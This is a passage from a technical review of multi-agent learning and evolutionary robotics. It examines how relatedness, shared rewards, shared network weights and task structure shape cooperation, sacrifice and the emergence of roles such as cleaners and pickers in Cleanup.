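A further experiment, with unrelated robots under individual selection, shows that sharing the proceeds of a job can end cooperation. For the first 300 generations, a large token earned 5 points for each of the two robots that pushed it, and the robots came to prefer large tokens. The researchers then divided the same 10 points equally among the whole team of ten. By generation 500, the robots preferred small tokens and the teams' scores had dropped significantly. A robot now gained only 1 point from helping to push a large token, the same as it could earn by pushing a small one alone. Under a full group reward, the other nine robots' points would also have counted in the pusher's favour.

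*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, a later review, describes the unrelated robots as turning to small tokens to maximise their own fitness, but they did so only under individual selection. None of the experiment's tasks rewarded specialisation, so it shows when robots will do costly work, but not when the same robots will keep doing it as a role.

### Hamilton's rule in robots

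The 2009 experiment compared only clones and unrelated agents. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) also tested degrees of relatedness between those extremes. Groups of eight simulated robots collected food items, and one output of each robot's network determined whether it kept or shared an item. A robot earned c points for keeping an item and nothing for sharing it, but sharing gave the other seven b points, divided equally.

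The researchers set relatedness by varying the mix of clones in each group. In a group of seven clones and one unrelated robot, for example, 21 of the 28 pairs are genetically identical, so relatedness is 0.75. They tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit. For each of the 25 combinations, they let 20 populations of 1,600 robots evolve for 500 generations.

In every case, sharing became common when relatedness (r) was above c/b and rare when r was below it. When the two were equal, robots shared about half of the items on average, as they had at the start, and sharing varied far more between populations. Hamilton's rule predicts this too, because selection favours neither behaviour when r equals c/b, so the level of sharing changes by chance.

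The rule held even though the robots violated some assumptions that biologists often make when deriving it. In one set of tests, a single moderate mutation changed foraging performance by more than 25% in about 40% of the robots, so selection was not acting only on small differences. But the benefits added up by design, since a shared item was worth b whatever the other robots did. The experiment therefore does not resolve the dispute over cases like the guard's, in which a second helper achieves less than the first.

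Waibel and colleagues call a robot's score its inclusive fitness, but the score counted only the points that the robot itself received, so relatedness could affect the outcome only through inheritance. In the experiments of Rosseau and colleagues, the reward itself depended on similarity, and the agents did not reproduce. A concern for others' payoffs can thus come from either inheritance or the reward, and an agent with an individual reward can evolve to help others if they carry the same genes.

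Simulations in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* support the same conclusion. Robots paired with clones evolved to help each other often in all ten runs, while robots paired with strangers helped less than they would have by chance.

None of this produced a self-sacrificing role. In a group of clones that all share, each robot gives up its own items and receives part of the others', so no robot is consistently worse off.

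### Kin selection without a score

In both of Waibel's experiments, the researchers decided which points counted towards reproduction. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) removed that decision in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*. They released 2,000 agents with random networks into a 100-by-100 grid where plants grew. An agent gained energy by eating, lost it by acting, died when it ran out and could reproduce when it had enough. Each child received a slightly altered copy of its parent's weights.

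An agent could also give one plant's worth of energy to a neighbour. It could see which nearby agents were infants and which were its own offspring. Since children are near-copies of their parents, relatedness is close to 1, and Hamilton's rule predicts feeding whenever the energy is worth more to the child than to the parent. The researchers varied how much the energy was worth to infants by making it harder for them to move, eat or get energy from food.

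In simulations where food from others lengthened infants' lives more, agents fed each other more and directed more of the feeding to their own young. The estimated benefit accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of the amount of feeding. This estimate is rough because it compares the lifespans of infants that received food with those of infants that did not, and infants that die early have less time to receive any.

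Taylor-Davies and colleagues then tested two ways help could reach kin. Preventing parents from recognising their offspring weakened the pattern somewhat. Placing newborns at random locations weakened it much more, which suggests that staying close matters more than recognition. But an agent can feed only an adjacent neighbour, so random birthplaces also deprive parents of most chances to feed their young.

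The experiment shows that costly feeding can evolve without a group reward, a group score or any explicit measure of fitness. But it is weak evidence about sterile workers, because a parent that feeds its young helps its own descendants.

### Evolving the reward itself

Agents that learn from rewards can also inherit how they compute those rewards. Wang and colleagues used this kind of inheritance in an early study of Cleanup and of Harvest, a game in which apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby and stop growing when none do. They drew five agents for each episode from a population of 50. Each agent had its own policy network, trained by reinforcement learning. In most versions, each agent also had a reward network, which used all five players' recent payoffs to compute the extra term in the agent's reward. The reward network evolved, changing more slowly than the policy network.

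The researchers varied which agents shared a reward network and which agents played together. Assortative matching grouped together the agents that had recently cooperated the most. In Cleanup, the grouping depended on how much time each agent had spent cleaning.

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Total near 0 | Total near 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
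| One per agent, selected on that agent's payoff | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent, selected on that agent's payoff | Assortative | High | High |
| One for all five players, selected on the group's payoff | Random | High | High |

Agents in Harvest get a total of 400 by picking apples as fast as they can. Giving each agent its own reward network helped little when partners were random, because those networks mostly evolved to reward selfish behavior. Assortative matching resembles relatedness because a helper's partners are likely to be helpers too. But it didn't help without reward networks, probably because each policy kept learning from its own payoff.

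Agents with a shared reward network cooperated with random partners, even though their policies had separate weights and still evolved based on individual payoffs. Sacrifice therefore did not require a shared policy. However, this version changed two things at once, since it gave the five players the same reward network and selected that network on the group's payoff. The experiment cannot separate the effects of kinship from those of group selection, because five copies of a reward network are like clones, and their individual payoffs add up to the group's total.

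In Cleanup, a simple evolved network that made other players' payoffs rewarding was enough, which amounts to a mixed reward. Harvest seemed to need a more complex network, perhaps to discourage overpicking. Payoffs were less equal in Cleanup than in Harvest, even when the total was high. One would expect this if some agents cleaned while others ate, but it does not show that the same agents always cleaned.

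### Why shared weights are not shared genes

Learning agents that run the same network do not make sacrifices for one another, as clones might, if each agent has an individual reward. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents with shared weights in *SocialJax*, a collection of social dilemmas, and found that individual rewards still led to selfish play. In their version of Cleanup, the total return was 0 with individual rewards and 970 with a common one.

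In the guard example, suppose four copies of one network each guard with probability q and receive individual rewards. When one copy guards, it loses 3 points, so the algorithm makes guarding less likely. The 2 points each teammate gains do not offset this, because a teammate gets them whether or not it guards too. The shared network learns to stop guarding, just as four separate networks would.

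With the same payoffs, an evolutionary algorithm that compares teams of clones gets a different result, because it changes q for all four team members at once. Guarding spreads until q reaches about 0.29, the value at which random guarding benefits a team most.

Copies of a network behave like kin only if the learning algorithm gives each copy's actions credit for what the other copies gain. A group reward does this whether or not the agents share weights, as the credit-assignment view predicts.

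### The cost of sameness

Sharing weights can even prevent a role from forming. Four identical agents that see the same things and cannot communicate must all guard with the same probability. At the best probability, 0.29, nobody guards in 25% of rounds, exactly one agent does in 41%, and two or more do in 34%. The team total averages 1.66, compared with 3 for a team with one fixed guard.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that when all agents receive the same reward and no small change to their common policy would improve it, no agent can do better by changing alone. In one of their examples, two driverless taxis earn 2 if they serve different destinations and 1 if they choose the same one. Identical taxis can do no better than toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average.

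Such a policy can still be unstable if agents change in different directions. In the guard example, if one agent raises its probability of guarding by 0.1 and another lowers its own by 0.1, the team total rises by about 0.03. The gain grows as the two move further apart, so a group reward can turn a small initial difference into a fixed role. Agents with separate weights can diverge in this way, but agents with shared weights can do so only if something in their observations distinguishes them.

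Identical agents may also do best to avoid a role. In another example, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action A, and slightly more if exactly one chooses B and the rest choose C. Any other combination earns nothing. Robots that choose between B and C at random get the right combination at most 39% of the time, so they should all choose A.

Biologists describe a related problem in insects whose queens and workers develop from the same genome but need different bodies and behaviour. A gene variant that enlarges the ovaries might help a queen lay more eggs but leave a worker with less energy for foraging. In *Building a new research framework for social evolution*, Pennell, Holman and colleagues (2018) call this caste antagonism and expect it to keep both castes from reaching their best form.

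Some evidence fits this idea. In the ant *Lasius niger*, especially fertile queens tend to produce more fertile workers. One analysis of honeybees found about 134 gene transcripts that appear to affect fertility in the same direction in queens and workers. However, Pennell and colleagues note that nobody has measured whether genes that improve a queen's overall fitness lower a worker's, and the claim that fertility harms workers is partly a hypothesis.

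Insects can reduce the conflict by using the same genome differently in each caste. For example, a gene may duplicate, and one copy can then become more active in queens and the other in workers. Some genes involved in egg production seem to have evolved this way.

### One adapter or seven

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, compared shared and separate weights under the same group reward. They trained small language models to play Cleanup in teams of seven. All seven agents ran the same frozen model, and training changed only adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to it. Each agent had its own adapter in the main version, while all seven shared one in another version.

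The models chose from a list of actions, such as eating a particular apple or going to the river, and a separate program carried out the movements. The reward was the number of apples the whole team ate. The algorithm compared four attempts at a time and gave every agent the same advantage, so no agent had an individual incentive to eat or clean.

The table gives average results over 20 test episodes. In Overcooked, two cooks deliver soups. The version of Harvest is similar to the one Wang and colleagues used. In the last row, the model writes its own commands instead of using the menu.

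| Weights and actions | Cleanup, apples | Overcooked, soups | Harvest, apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters, menu | 93.3 | 6.8 | 95.7 |
| One shared adapter, menu | 0.1 | 2.3 | 90.4 |
| Separate adapters, written commands | 59.7 | 0 | 91.7 |

With separate adapters, the Cleanup team split into three eaters, three cleaners and one agent that hardly moved, though nobody had assigned these roles. The eaters took about 57 to 60 apples each and the cleaners took none. (The eaters' total exceeds the team's average of 93, so these counts presumably come from a different evaluation.) With one shared adapter, all the agents behaved similarly. The team's score occasionally jumped to about 55 during training, then fell back as the agents all did one job and neglected the other.

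The cleaners' role fits the definition of sacrifice well, since they ate nothing while their work fed the others. It is also strong evidence against the idea that learning agents must share all their weights to make sacrifices. The agents shared the frozen model, but so did the team with one adapter, which failed.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Seven adapters have seven times as many trainable weights as one, so the difference could partly reflect capacity. The small gap in Harvest, where agents can all behave alike, makes this less likely, although the untrained model with a menu already collected 77 apples there. Mao and Perrault compared the versions using one training run each, and checked which agents took which roles in only one run. The score with separate adapters stayed high across five runs, averaging 92.9 apples.

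Separate weights were not enough either. When the models wrote their own commands, all seven agents ate apples, and the one that ate the most changed from episode to episode. Mao and Perrault think the menu helped each agent settle on a few types of action, which training could then reinforce.

In the Overcooked results, separate agents came to depend on each other only when the task required it, as the division-of-labour view predicts. In the kitchen used for the table, each cook could make soup alone, but one did most of the work while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. In another kitchen, neither cook could finish a soup without ingredients passed across the counter. There, the trained pair delivered 7.6 soups, and neither cook delivered any alone.

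### How identical networks can differ

Agents with shared weights can still act differently if they observe different things. Emmons and colleagues make this point about policies that depend on an agent's situation. Waibel and colleagues make a similar point about clones, which can specialise through different starting conditions, development or learning. The cells of a body, for example, share genes but do different jobs. In the guard example, the single rule "guard if you are nearest the entrance" gives the team its full 3 points a round if one agent is always nearest.

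The differences have to be coordinated. If each agent privately tosses a weighted coin and guards on heads, the result is the same as acting at random, and the team's average returns to 1.66. Agents can coordinate through a signal that selects exactly one of them, such as a position, an identifying number or a role description like those in *Avalon-M1*.

Training may not make use of such a signal. In Mao and Perrault's experiment, the standard Cleanup prompt gave each agent its number and location, so a single adapter could in principle have learned to send some agents to the river and others to the apples. It did not, which suggests that the difficulty lay in learning the roles rather than representing them.

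Identical agents can also create a lasting difference between themselves if they remember the previous round. Suppose each agent repeats its last action if exactly one agent guarded in the previous round, and otherwise guards with probability one quarter. Exactly one agent guards in 42% of the rounds where they choose at random, so the team finds a guard after 2.4 rounds on average. From then on, the same agent guards every round and loses 3 points each time, although it has the same weights as the three teammates it protects.

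## Does more reward sharing bring more sacrifice and sharper roles?

Hamilton's rule predicts that agents will start to make a sacrifice once the weight w on the others' payoffs reaches a threshold, such as 0.5 for the first guard. The credit-assignment view predicts a trade-off, because a reward that includes more of the others' payoffs matches the group's goal better but depends less on what the agent itself did. Experiments support both predictions. More sharing usually brings more sacrifice, but full sharing can bring more sacrifice than the task needs.

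### Early experiments

The roboticist Tucker Balch compared shared and individual rewards in *Learning Roles* (1997), using simulated soccer robots that learned by reinforcement. The robots tended to specialise when the whole team received the same reward, but converged to identical policies when each received its own. In Balch's later experiments on foraging, individual rewards gave the least specialisation and also the best performance. Robots can all forage in the same way, but a soccer team needs different roles because its goal is left open if every player chases the ball.

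OpenAI made reward sharing adjustable in OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term "team spirit" for the share a of each agent's reward that comes from the team's average. OpenAI kept team spirit low early in training, so that agents could learn basic skills from a less noisy reward, and raised it later. With five agents, even a team spirit of 0.8 makes w only 0.44.

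### Why partial sharing could work best

The guard example shows how the threshold and the trade-off are related. Suppose the teammates' payoffs also vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's action, with a combined standard deviation of 1. A mixed reward includes a fraction w of this noise. Guarding an unguarded team changes the agent's reward by 6w − 3, while collecting a point for itself adds 1 whatever w is. The table divides each effect by the noise.

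| w | Guarding | Collecting a point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

More sharing makes the sacrifice easier to learn but ordinary productive work harder, so a group that needs both may do best with w somewhat above the threshold.

### Measuring the threshold

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, define a measure of how much sharing a dilemma requires. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its payoff and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent does best by cooperating, whatever the others do. The corresponding weight is

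w = (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s).

In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, the self-interest level is 3/4. That makes w equal to 1/3, the ratio of cost to benefit, as in Hamilton's rule. If the benefit of 3 is divided equally among more players, the level falls to 3/5 with three players in the game and 1/4 with ten, but w stays at 1/3. Each agent in a larger group gives away more in total without valuing any one teammate more.

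Players can give away less of their payoffs when they target whom they share with. If players stand in a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only the next, every player can keep 3/4 of its payoff and give the rest to the player that helps it.

Equal sharing also does not settle who takes which role. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the total payoff is highest when exactly two players cooperate. The cooperators then get 1.5 each and the third player gets 4. Equal sharing can make all three such arrangements stable but cannot determine which one occurs, just as a group reward does not determine which agent guards. An unequal contract can settle the roles. One player splits 8/11 of its payoff between the other two, and each of those two gives 8/11 of its own payoff to the other. Cooperating is now the best choice for those two, and defecting is the best choice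 for the first player. After the transfers, the cooperators have 2.95 each and the defector has 1.09, so the contract both assigns the cooperating roles and compensates the players who take them.

Most games are too complex to solve this way. For these, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the level by training agents with separate networks. They began with one agent, added others until the game was full, and rewarded each for its own payoff. They then increased reward sharing in steps, training the agents further at each one. This is a demanding test because the agents start with selfish policies and have to abandon habits they have already learned.

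The table gives the average total payoff of seven agents over five runs, with the shares converted to w.

| w | Share kept (s) | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 3,646 | 295 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 4,173 | 540 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4,613 | 510 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 4,289 | 524 |

Harvest has a clear threshold, as the total almost doubles when w rises from 0.33 to 0.4. Cleanup improves more gradually. Willis and colleagues place its threshold between 0.4 and 0.5, but they treated differences as significant if the p-value was below 0.1. Under the more common limit of 0.05, a w of 0.4 would also have been enough. In both games, sharing more than the threshold brought no further gain. When they trained agents that had previously only played alone, sharing at the threshold did better than a full group reward.

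In one recorded Cleanup run, reward sharing turned an occasional sacrifice into a role. Before sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left once apples appeared, and returned only when the apples ran out. After training with shared rewards, one of the three cleaned full time and ate nothing.

Sharing did not help in a third game, *Externality Mushrooms*. Its red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones reward everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run by eating green ones. Individual and group interests therefore did not conflict, and performance fell slightly as sharing increased.

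### Mixing three rewards in Cleanup

In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six agents in three pairs. Each agent's reward combined its own payoff, its pair's average and the whole group's average. They tried 21 mixtures, with eight runs of each. The table shows four of these mixtures and the roles that typically emerged.

| Mixture | w for partner | w for each other agent | Cleaners | Average reward |
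|---|---|---|---|---|
| All group | 1 | 1 | 4 | 230.3 |
| 20% own, 80% group | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 305.5 |
| 20% own, 80% pair | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 299.4 |
| 40% own, 60% pair | 0.43 | 0 | Fewer than 2 full-time | 249.8 |

Agents rewarded only for their own payoff did worst. Full sharing produced the most sacrifice but not the best division of roles, since four agents cleaned and only two picked. Making a fifth of the reward individual moved two cleaners to the orchard and raised the average payoff by 33%. The agents specialised in both cases, but the number in each role changed.

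Radke and colleagues suggest that the extra cleaners did not learn to pick because they already received so much reward from the pickers. The reward sizes fit this explanation. Under full sharing, an apple adds 1/6 to the reward of the agent that eats it. Under the mixture with 20% individual reward, it adds 1/3, so the benefit of picking is easier to detect. This mixture's w of 0.4 is also close to the threshold Willis and colleagues measured in their version of the game.

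Rewarding pairs worked for another reason. In two of the three pairs, one agent cleaned while its partner picked, which gave the group the two cleaners it needed. A different number of pairs might not have produced the right number of cleaners.

The role counts are limited evidence because they come from a single run of each mixture, chosen to represent the most common behaviour. The study also measured equality after agents shared their rewards, so full sharing is perfectly equal by definition, even though only two of the six agents were picking apples.

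In a follow-up study, *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, Radke and Tilbury (2023) let agents adjust their own mixtures during training. With a fixed full group reward, the agents now split into three cleaners and three pickers, not four and two. The researchers had updated their training software, which also slowed learning, so the exact split under full sharing may depend on such details. Agents that started with full sharing but could change it earned about 21% more. In the run the study describes, one of three cleaners switched to picking. Radke and Tilbury ran each version only four times.

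Sharing can also affect behaviour it does not reward. Radke and colleagues had 25 agents in five teams play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When each agent's reward was its team's average, agents learned to cooperate with teammates, and almost all also cooperated with outsiders, whose payoffs they did not share. Hamilton's threshold does not predict this. The researchers think rewards from teammates encouraged cooperation in general, which would make cooperation with outsiders a side effect of learning.

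### Larger groups

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group, varied the number of agents that share a reward. One task had a switch that gave no reward itself but let agents collect a reward elsewhere. A lone agent achieved 25% of the best possible result, while a pair achieved 67%. An agent with a partner can receive a share of the reward just as it visits the switch, so it learns the switch's value more easily.

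Groups gained less and less as they grew beyond two agents. Radke and colleagues prove that as a group grows, its average reward approaches a constant, so each agent receives nearly the same amount whatever it does. Agents in the larger groups visited the switch more often than was useful and collected too little, the same excess of sacrifice as in Cleanup under full sharing.

In Cleanup, average reward was highest in groups of two or four, where half the agents cleaned the river and half picked apples. In the group of four, each cleaner took one half of the river. The group of six had three cleaners, but two of them worked on the same stretch without producing many more apples. The agents' actions were least random in pairs and became more random as groups grew, which suggests that their roles became less distinct. However, the map stayed the same size, so each agent in a large group had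 less useful work to do, and this crowding may explain part of the fall in average reward.

### Regard for others

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide benefits between self and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave this preference to learning agents as an angle. At 0° an agent wants everything for itself, at 45° it wants as much as the others get on average, and at 90° it wants everything to go to the others. Its reward was

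own payoff − k × |preferred angle − actual angle|,

where k sets the strength of the preference. The angle concerns only how payoffs are divided, not how large they are, so 45° is not the same as a group reward.

They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode. In some populations every agent had the same angle, and in others the angles varied around an average. The table gives results for Cleanup. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

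| Population | Average angle | Total payoff | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0° | −10 | 0.16 |
| Identical | 45° | 1 | 0.54 |
| Identical | 90° | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied | 45° | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied | 60° | 319 | 0.64 |
| Varied | 75° | 1,939 | 0.87 |

When all agents were equally altruistic, they developed sharp roles: most supported the group, while a few ate, against their own preference. McKee and colleagues compare this to the lazy-agent problem, since agents can satisfy their preference without learning the whole task. Sharper roles did not mean better results, as the best populations with varied preferences had a much higher total payoff and more equal individual payoffs.

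It is less clear that variety caused the improvement, because the study has no identical population at 75°. Its best varied population therefore differs from the altruists in average angle as well as in variety. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, both kinds of population earned almost nothing in Cleanup. In Harvest, the identical altruists had the highest total of any population.

Differences in angle seem to influence who makes the sacrifice. In one mixed population, agents with higher angles cleaned significantly more. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in *Externality Mushrooms*. The paper uses a simpler reward that adds the others' average payoff directly, with a weight that depends on the angle. For five players, 60° corresponds to a w of 0.43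 and 75° to 0.93. Selfish agents all ate a similar mix of mushrooms. When the angles differed, agents with higher angles tended to eat more of the mushrooms that benefit others, including a blue kind that gives the eater nothing. Different weights can therefore produce different roles even in a game where Willis and colleagues found that equal sharing did not raise the total reward.

Agents can also learn these weights. In *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) have each agent learn how much of its reward to give to each of the others. The shares an agent receives describe its role, and its policy takes this description as an input. Two further training terms keep the number of distinct sharing patterns small and make each agent's role recognisable from its behaviour. Li and colleagues report a stable division of labour in several social dilemmas.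 Wang and colleagues had earlier evolved the reward in Cleanup without such terms. The newer method can build roles, but it cannot show that shared reward alone creates them, because the training also encourages agents to differ.

### Changing only the reward

*Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (Pais, July 2026) compared two reward schemes while keeping the network, task and algorithm the same. Pais trained teams of five agents in a combat game based on StarCraft. The game randomly assigned each agent one of three unit types, and all five ran the same network. Under individual reward, each agent received a share of the team's reward based on the damage it had done. Under shared reward, each received the team's average.

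Pais then tested whether a simple classifier could identify an agent's unit type from the network's internal activity. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. In half of the conditions, Pais hid each agent's type from that agent.

| Own type | Reward | Type identified | Difference in actions | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Individual | 73% | 1.23 | 48% |
| Visible | Shared | 75% | 1.07 | 39% |
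| Hidden | Individual | 49% | 1.13 | 39% |
| Hidden | Shared | 49% | 0.98 | 24% |

The network still contained information about the agents' types when rewards were shared, but this information was weaker when agents could not see their own type, so the network had evidently obtained most of it from the observations. Agents with individual rewards acted more differently from one another and won more often than agents with shared rewards. With three runs per condition, these differences are uncertain for the conditions in which types were visible.

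This is evidence against the idea that shared reward erases the information a network needs for roles. But the game assigned these types, and none of them involved sacrifice, so the experiment does not test whether shared reward creates or removes a role like the guard's. In a second game with 48 agents, Pais could also tell high contributors from low ones, with 82% accuracy under individual reward and 87% under shared reward.

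### Why the results differ

The results probably conflict because useful work lowers an agent's individual reward in some tasks but not in others. Cleaning a river lowers it, so some sharing is necessary. In the combat game, an agent that does more damage helps its team and also raises its individual reward, so sharing mainly makes the reward less informative, and individual reward works as well or better. Balch's foraging robots fit this pattern too.

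The number of agents that a task needs in each role also matters. In the six-agent version of Cleanup, two cleaners were enough, and any more left fewer pickers. A task that needed four cleaners might favour more sharing. Full sharing makes extra cleaners harder to redirect. They would still gain by switching to picking, since the reward is the group's total, but that gain becomes a smaller part of a noisy reward.

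Some tasks produce roles under almost any reward because the agents have different abilities. In *Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ševčík (2026) trained knights and archers to fight zombies, some of which had shields that only knights could break. The agents learned to coordinate even with the game's original reward. The reward did affect how they worked together. Across seven reward schemes, one of them shared, their formations ranged from a tight mixed cluster to a front line of knights with archers behind. When archers could also break shields, the team's survival depended less on the knights.

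## Can the roles be predicted before training?

Before training a team on a group reward, an engineer may want to know whether the agents will divide into roles, how many will take each role, and which agent will get the worst one. In the guard example, the payoffs show that the team benefits from a guard and needs only one, but they give no reason to expect any particular agent to take the job. On the division-of-labour view, the task should determine the answers to the first two questions, and researchers have turned this idea into two tests that an engineer can apply before training.

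### A curvature test

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, derive their test from the formula for the group reward. Each agent divides one unit of effort among M tasks. An inner operator T turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and an outer operator U combines the scores into the group reward:

R = U(T(efforts on task 1), …, T(efforts on task M)).

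If T is the maximum, for example, a task's score is the largest effort that any one agent puts into it, so a second agent adds nothing. If U is the minimum, the reward equals the lowest task score, so the team cannot neglect any task. With both operators, the team needs one agent on every task.

The heterogeneity gain is the best reward the team can get, minus the best it can get if all its agents divide their effort the same way. It depends mainly on how T changes when the same total effort on a task is concentrated in fewer agents. T is Schur-convex if concentration raises the score and Schur-concave if concentration lowers it.

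Amir and colleagues prove that the gain is zero when T is Schur-concave, because the agents could always all switch to the team's average allocation. Every task would then receive the same total effort, spread more evenly, so no score would fall. When T is strictly Schur-convex and every task score counts towards the reward, the gain is positive unless the best uniform plan puts the whole team on one task. The proof starts from a uniform plan in which everyone splits their time, and raises the scores by reassigning the same total effort so that as many agents as possible work on only one task each.

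The outer operator has the opposite effect. If U favours uneven scores, the whole team can join the same task and doesn't need roles. The proof of this part assumes that the task scores always add up to the same total.

In many cases, T is the sum of some function g of each agent's effort, and the test is then whether g is convex. For g(x) = x^k, that means k > 1, so returns to effort accelerate.

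Two well-known games show how much depends on T. In a team version of Colonel Blotto, several commanders spread their troops across battlefields against a fixed opponent. Only the total number of troops on each battlefield matters, so the commanders gain nothing by following different plans. They would gain from different plans if troops under one commander fought better than the same number under two.

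In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect food items, and each agent can stand on only one item at a time. With six agents and four items that each need one collector, a team collects one item per step if all its agents choose the same item, and four if they spread out across the items. If each item needs two collectors, agents that split into three pairs can collect three items.

The guard example depends on the same detail. If an agent must guard for the whole round or not at all, agents with the same allocation can earn at most 0, while a team with one guard earns 3. But if the four agents can take turns guarding for a quarter of the round each, they all have the same allocation and still earn 3, so the gain from different allocations is zero.

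### Does the test predict what agents learn?

Amir and colleagues first trained four agents on a one-step game with four tasks, using different operators. They defined the learned gain as the difference in reward between agents with separate networks and agents that shared one. The agents observed nothing, so a shared network gave them all the same policy. The table gives averages over nine runs.

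| Outer, inner operator | Predicted gain, divisible effort | Learned | Predicted gain, one task per agent | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, maximum | 0.75 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Mean, maximum | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Minimum, mean | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Maximum, maximum | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.00 |

The third row shows again that whether a team needs roles can depend on whether its agents can split their time. If they can, each agent can give a quarter of its time to every task, but if each agent must choose one task, they have to choose different ones.

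The test also worked in games where agents move around. In one, two agents had to reach goals, and an agent's effort on a goal depended on its distance from that goal. When the reward required both goals to have an agent nearby, agents with separate networks went to different goals, while agents with a shared network tended to go to the midpoint. In a game of tag with two chasers and two escapees, the gain was 3.47 when the team earned a reward only if the chasers had caught both escapees. The test predicted a positive gain for two other rewards in this game. One gave 1.68, but the other gave 0.36 with a standard deviation of 1.44 between runs, which is too uncertain to confirm the prediction.

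Agents can learn different roles with a shared network, even in games where separate networks do better. When Amir and colleagues gave the agents in the goal game sensors to detect each other, agents with a shared network also learned to split up, and the advantage of separate networks shrank as the sensors' range grew.

The researchers also reversed the procedure by using a search algorithm to adjust the operators during training and make the gap between the two kinds of team as large as possible. As the theory predicts, the algorithm arrived at a convex inner operator and a concave outer one, even when it started from the opposite combination.

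These results support the division-of-labour view about whether agents will behave differently. They provide less evidence about whether roles will be lasting or self-sacrificing. The operators treat all agents alike, so agents that exchange jobs at every step earn the same reward as permanent specialists. The formula also has no term for what an agent loses by doing a job, so it treats a guard that gives up 3 points the same as a worker that gives up nothing.

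To use the test, an engineer must also know what the tasks are. *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms* describes simulated robots that evolved specialised jobs in a foraging task, although nobody had divided the work into subtasks beforehand. Selection acted only on the team's overall performance. In such cases, the engineer may not know the right list of tasks until after training.

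### Measuring how different the roles are

A common measure of role difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It uses the proportion of time that each agent spends on each kind of action. For agents with equal weight,

divergence = entropy of the average proportions − average entropy of each agent's proportions,

where entropy measures how varied the actions are. For two agents, the result runs from 0, when they do everything in the same proportions, to 1, when their actions do not overlap. If one agent always guards and the other guards half of the time, the divergence is 0.31.

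In the team of four, the divergence is 0.81 with one permanent guard and 0 over the whole episode with a fair rota. The measure therefore distinguishes roles from turn-taking if the record is long enough. Its maximum rises with group size, so values for teams of different sizes cannot be compared directly.

The divergence describes behaviour but not its cause. For example, two copies of one network score 1 if they start in separate rooms that allow different actions. A high score in one episode also does not show that the agents will keep their jobs in the next. The measure does not account for payoffs, so it cannot identify a sacrifice.

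### How far agents can work in parallel

Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, predict specialization from the environment instead of the reward formula. They start from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the speedup from adding more processors is limited by the part of a job they cannot share. Two cooks who can make soup side by side without getting in each other's way can each do the whole job, but if they would have to queue for the same pot, they should do better by dividing the work.

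Let f(i) be the fraction of the total time that subtask i takes, and B(i) the number of agents that can do it at once. Adding an Nth agent speeds up the subtask by a factor of

s(i) = min(N, B(i)) / min(N − 1, B(i)),

and speeds up the whole task by

S = 1 / Σ [f(i) / s(i)].

Suppose cooking and carrying each take half the time, and carrying has no bottleneck. With one pot, a second cook does not speed up the cooking, so S = 1 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33. With two pots, S = 2. The prediction is that agents specialise more when S is low.

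Mieczkowski and colleagues treat narrow passages less convincingly. They give each route a congestion score that is higher for worse bottlenecks, but they use it in the formula as if it were a capacity, where a higher number should mean less congestion.

They tested the prediction in Overcooked with pairs of agents that had separate networks and, in the end, a shared reward. In the first experiment, they trained a pair five times in each of 3,200 kitchens and measured the divergence in the highest-scoring run. Most pairs specialised either fully or hardly at all. The correlation between S and the divergence was −0.49, in the predicted direction. A classifier based on S correctly sorted 74% of cases into high and low specialisation, but about 75% of the pairs were highly specialised, so always guessing "high" would have done as well. The classifier was more informative when it predicted "high",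 which was correct 93% of the time.

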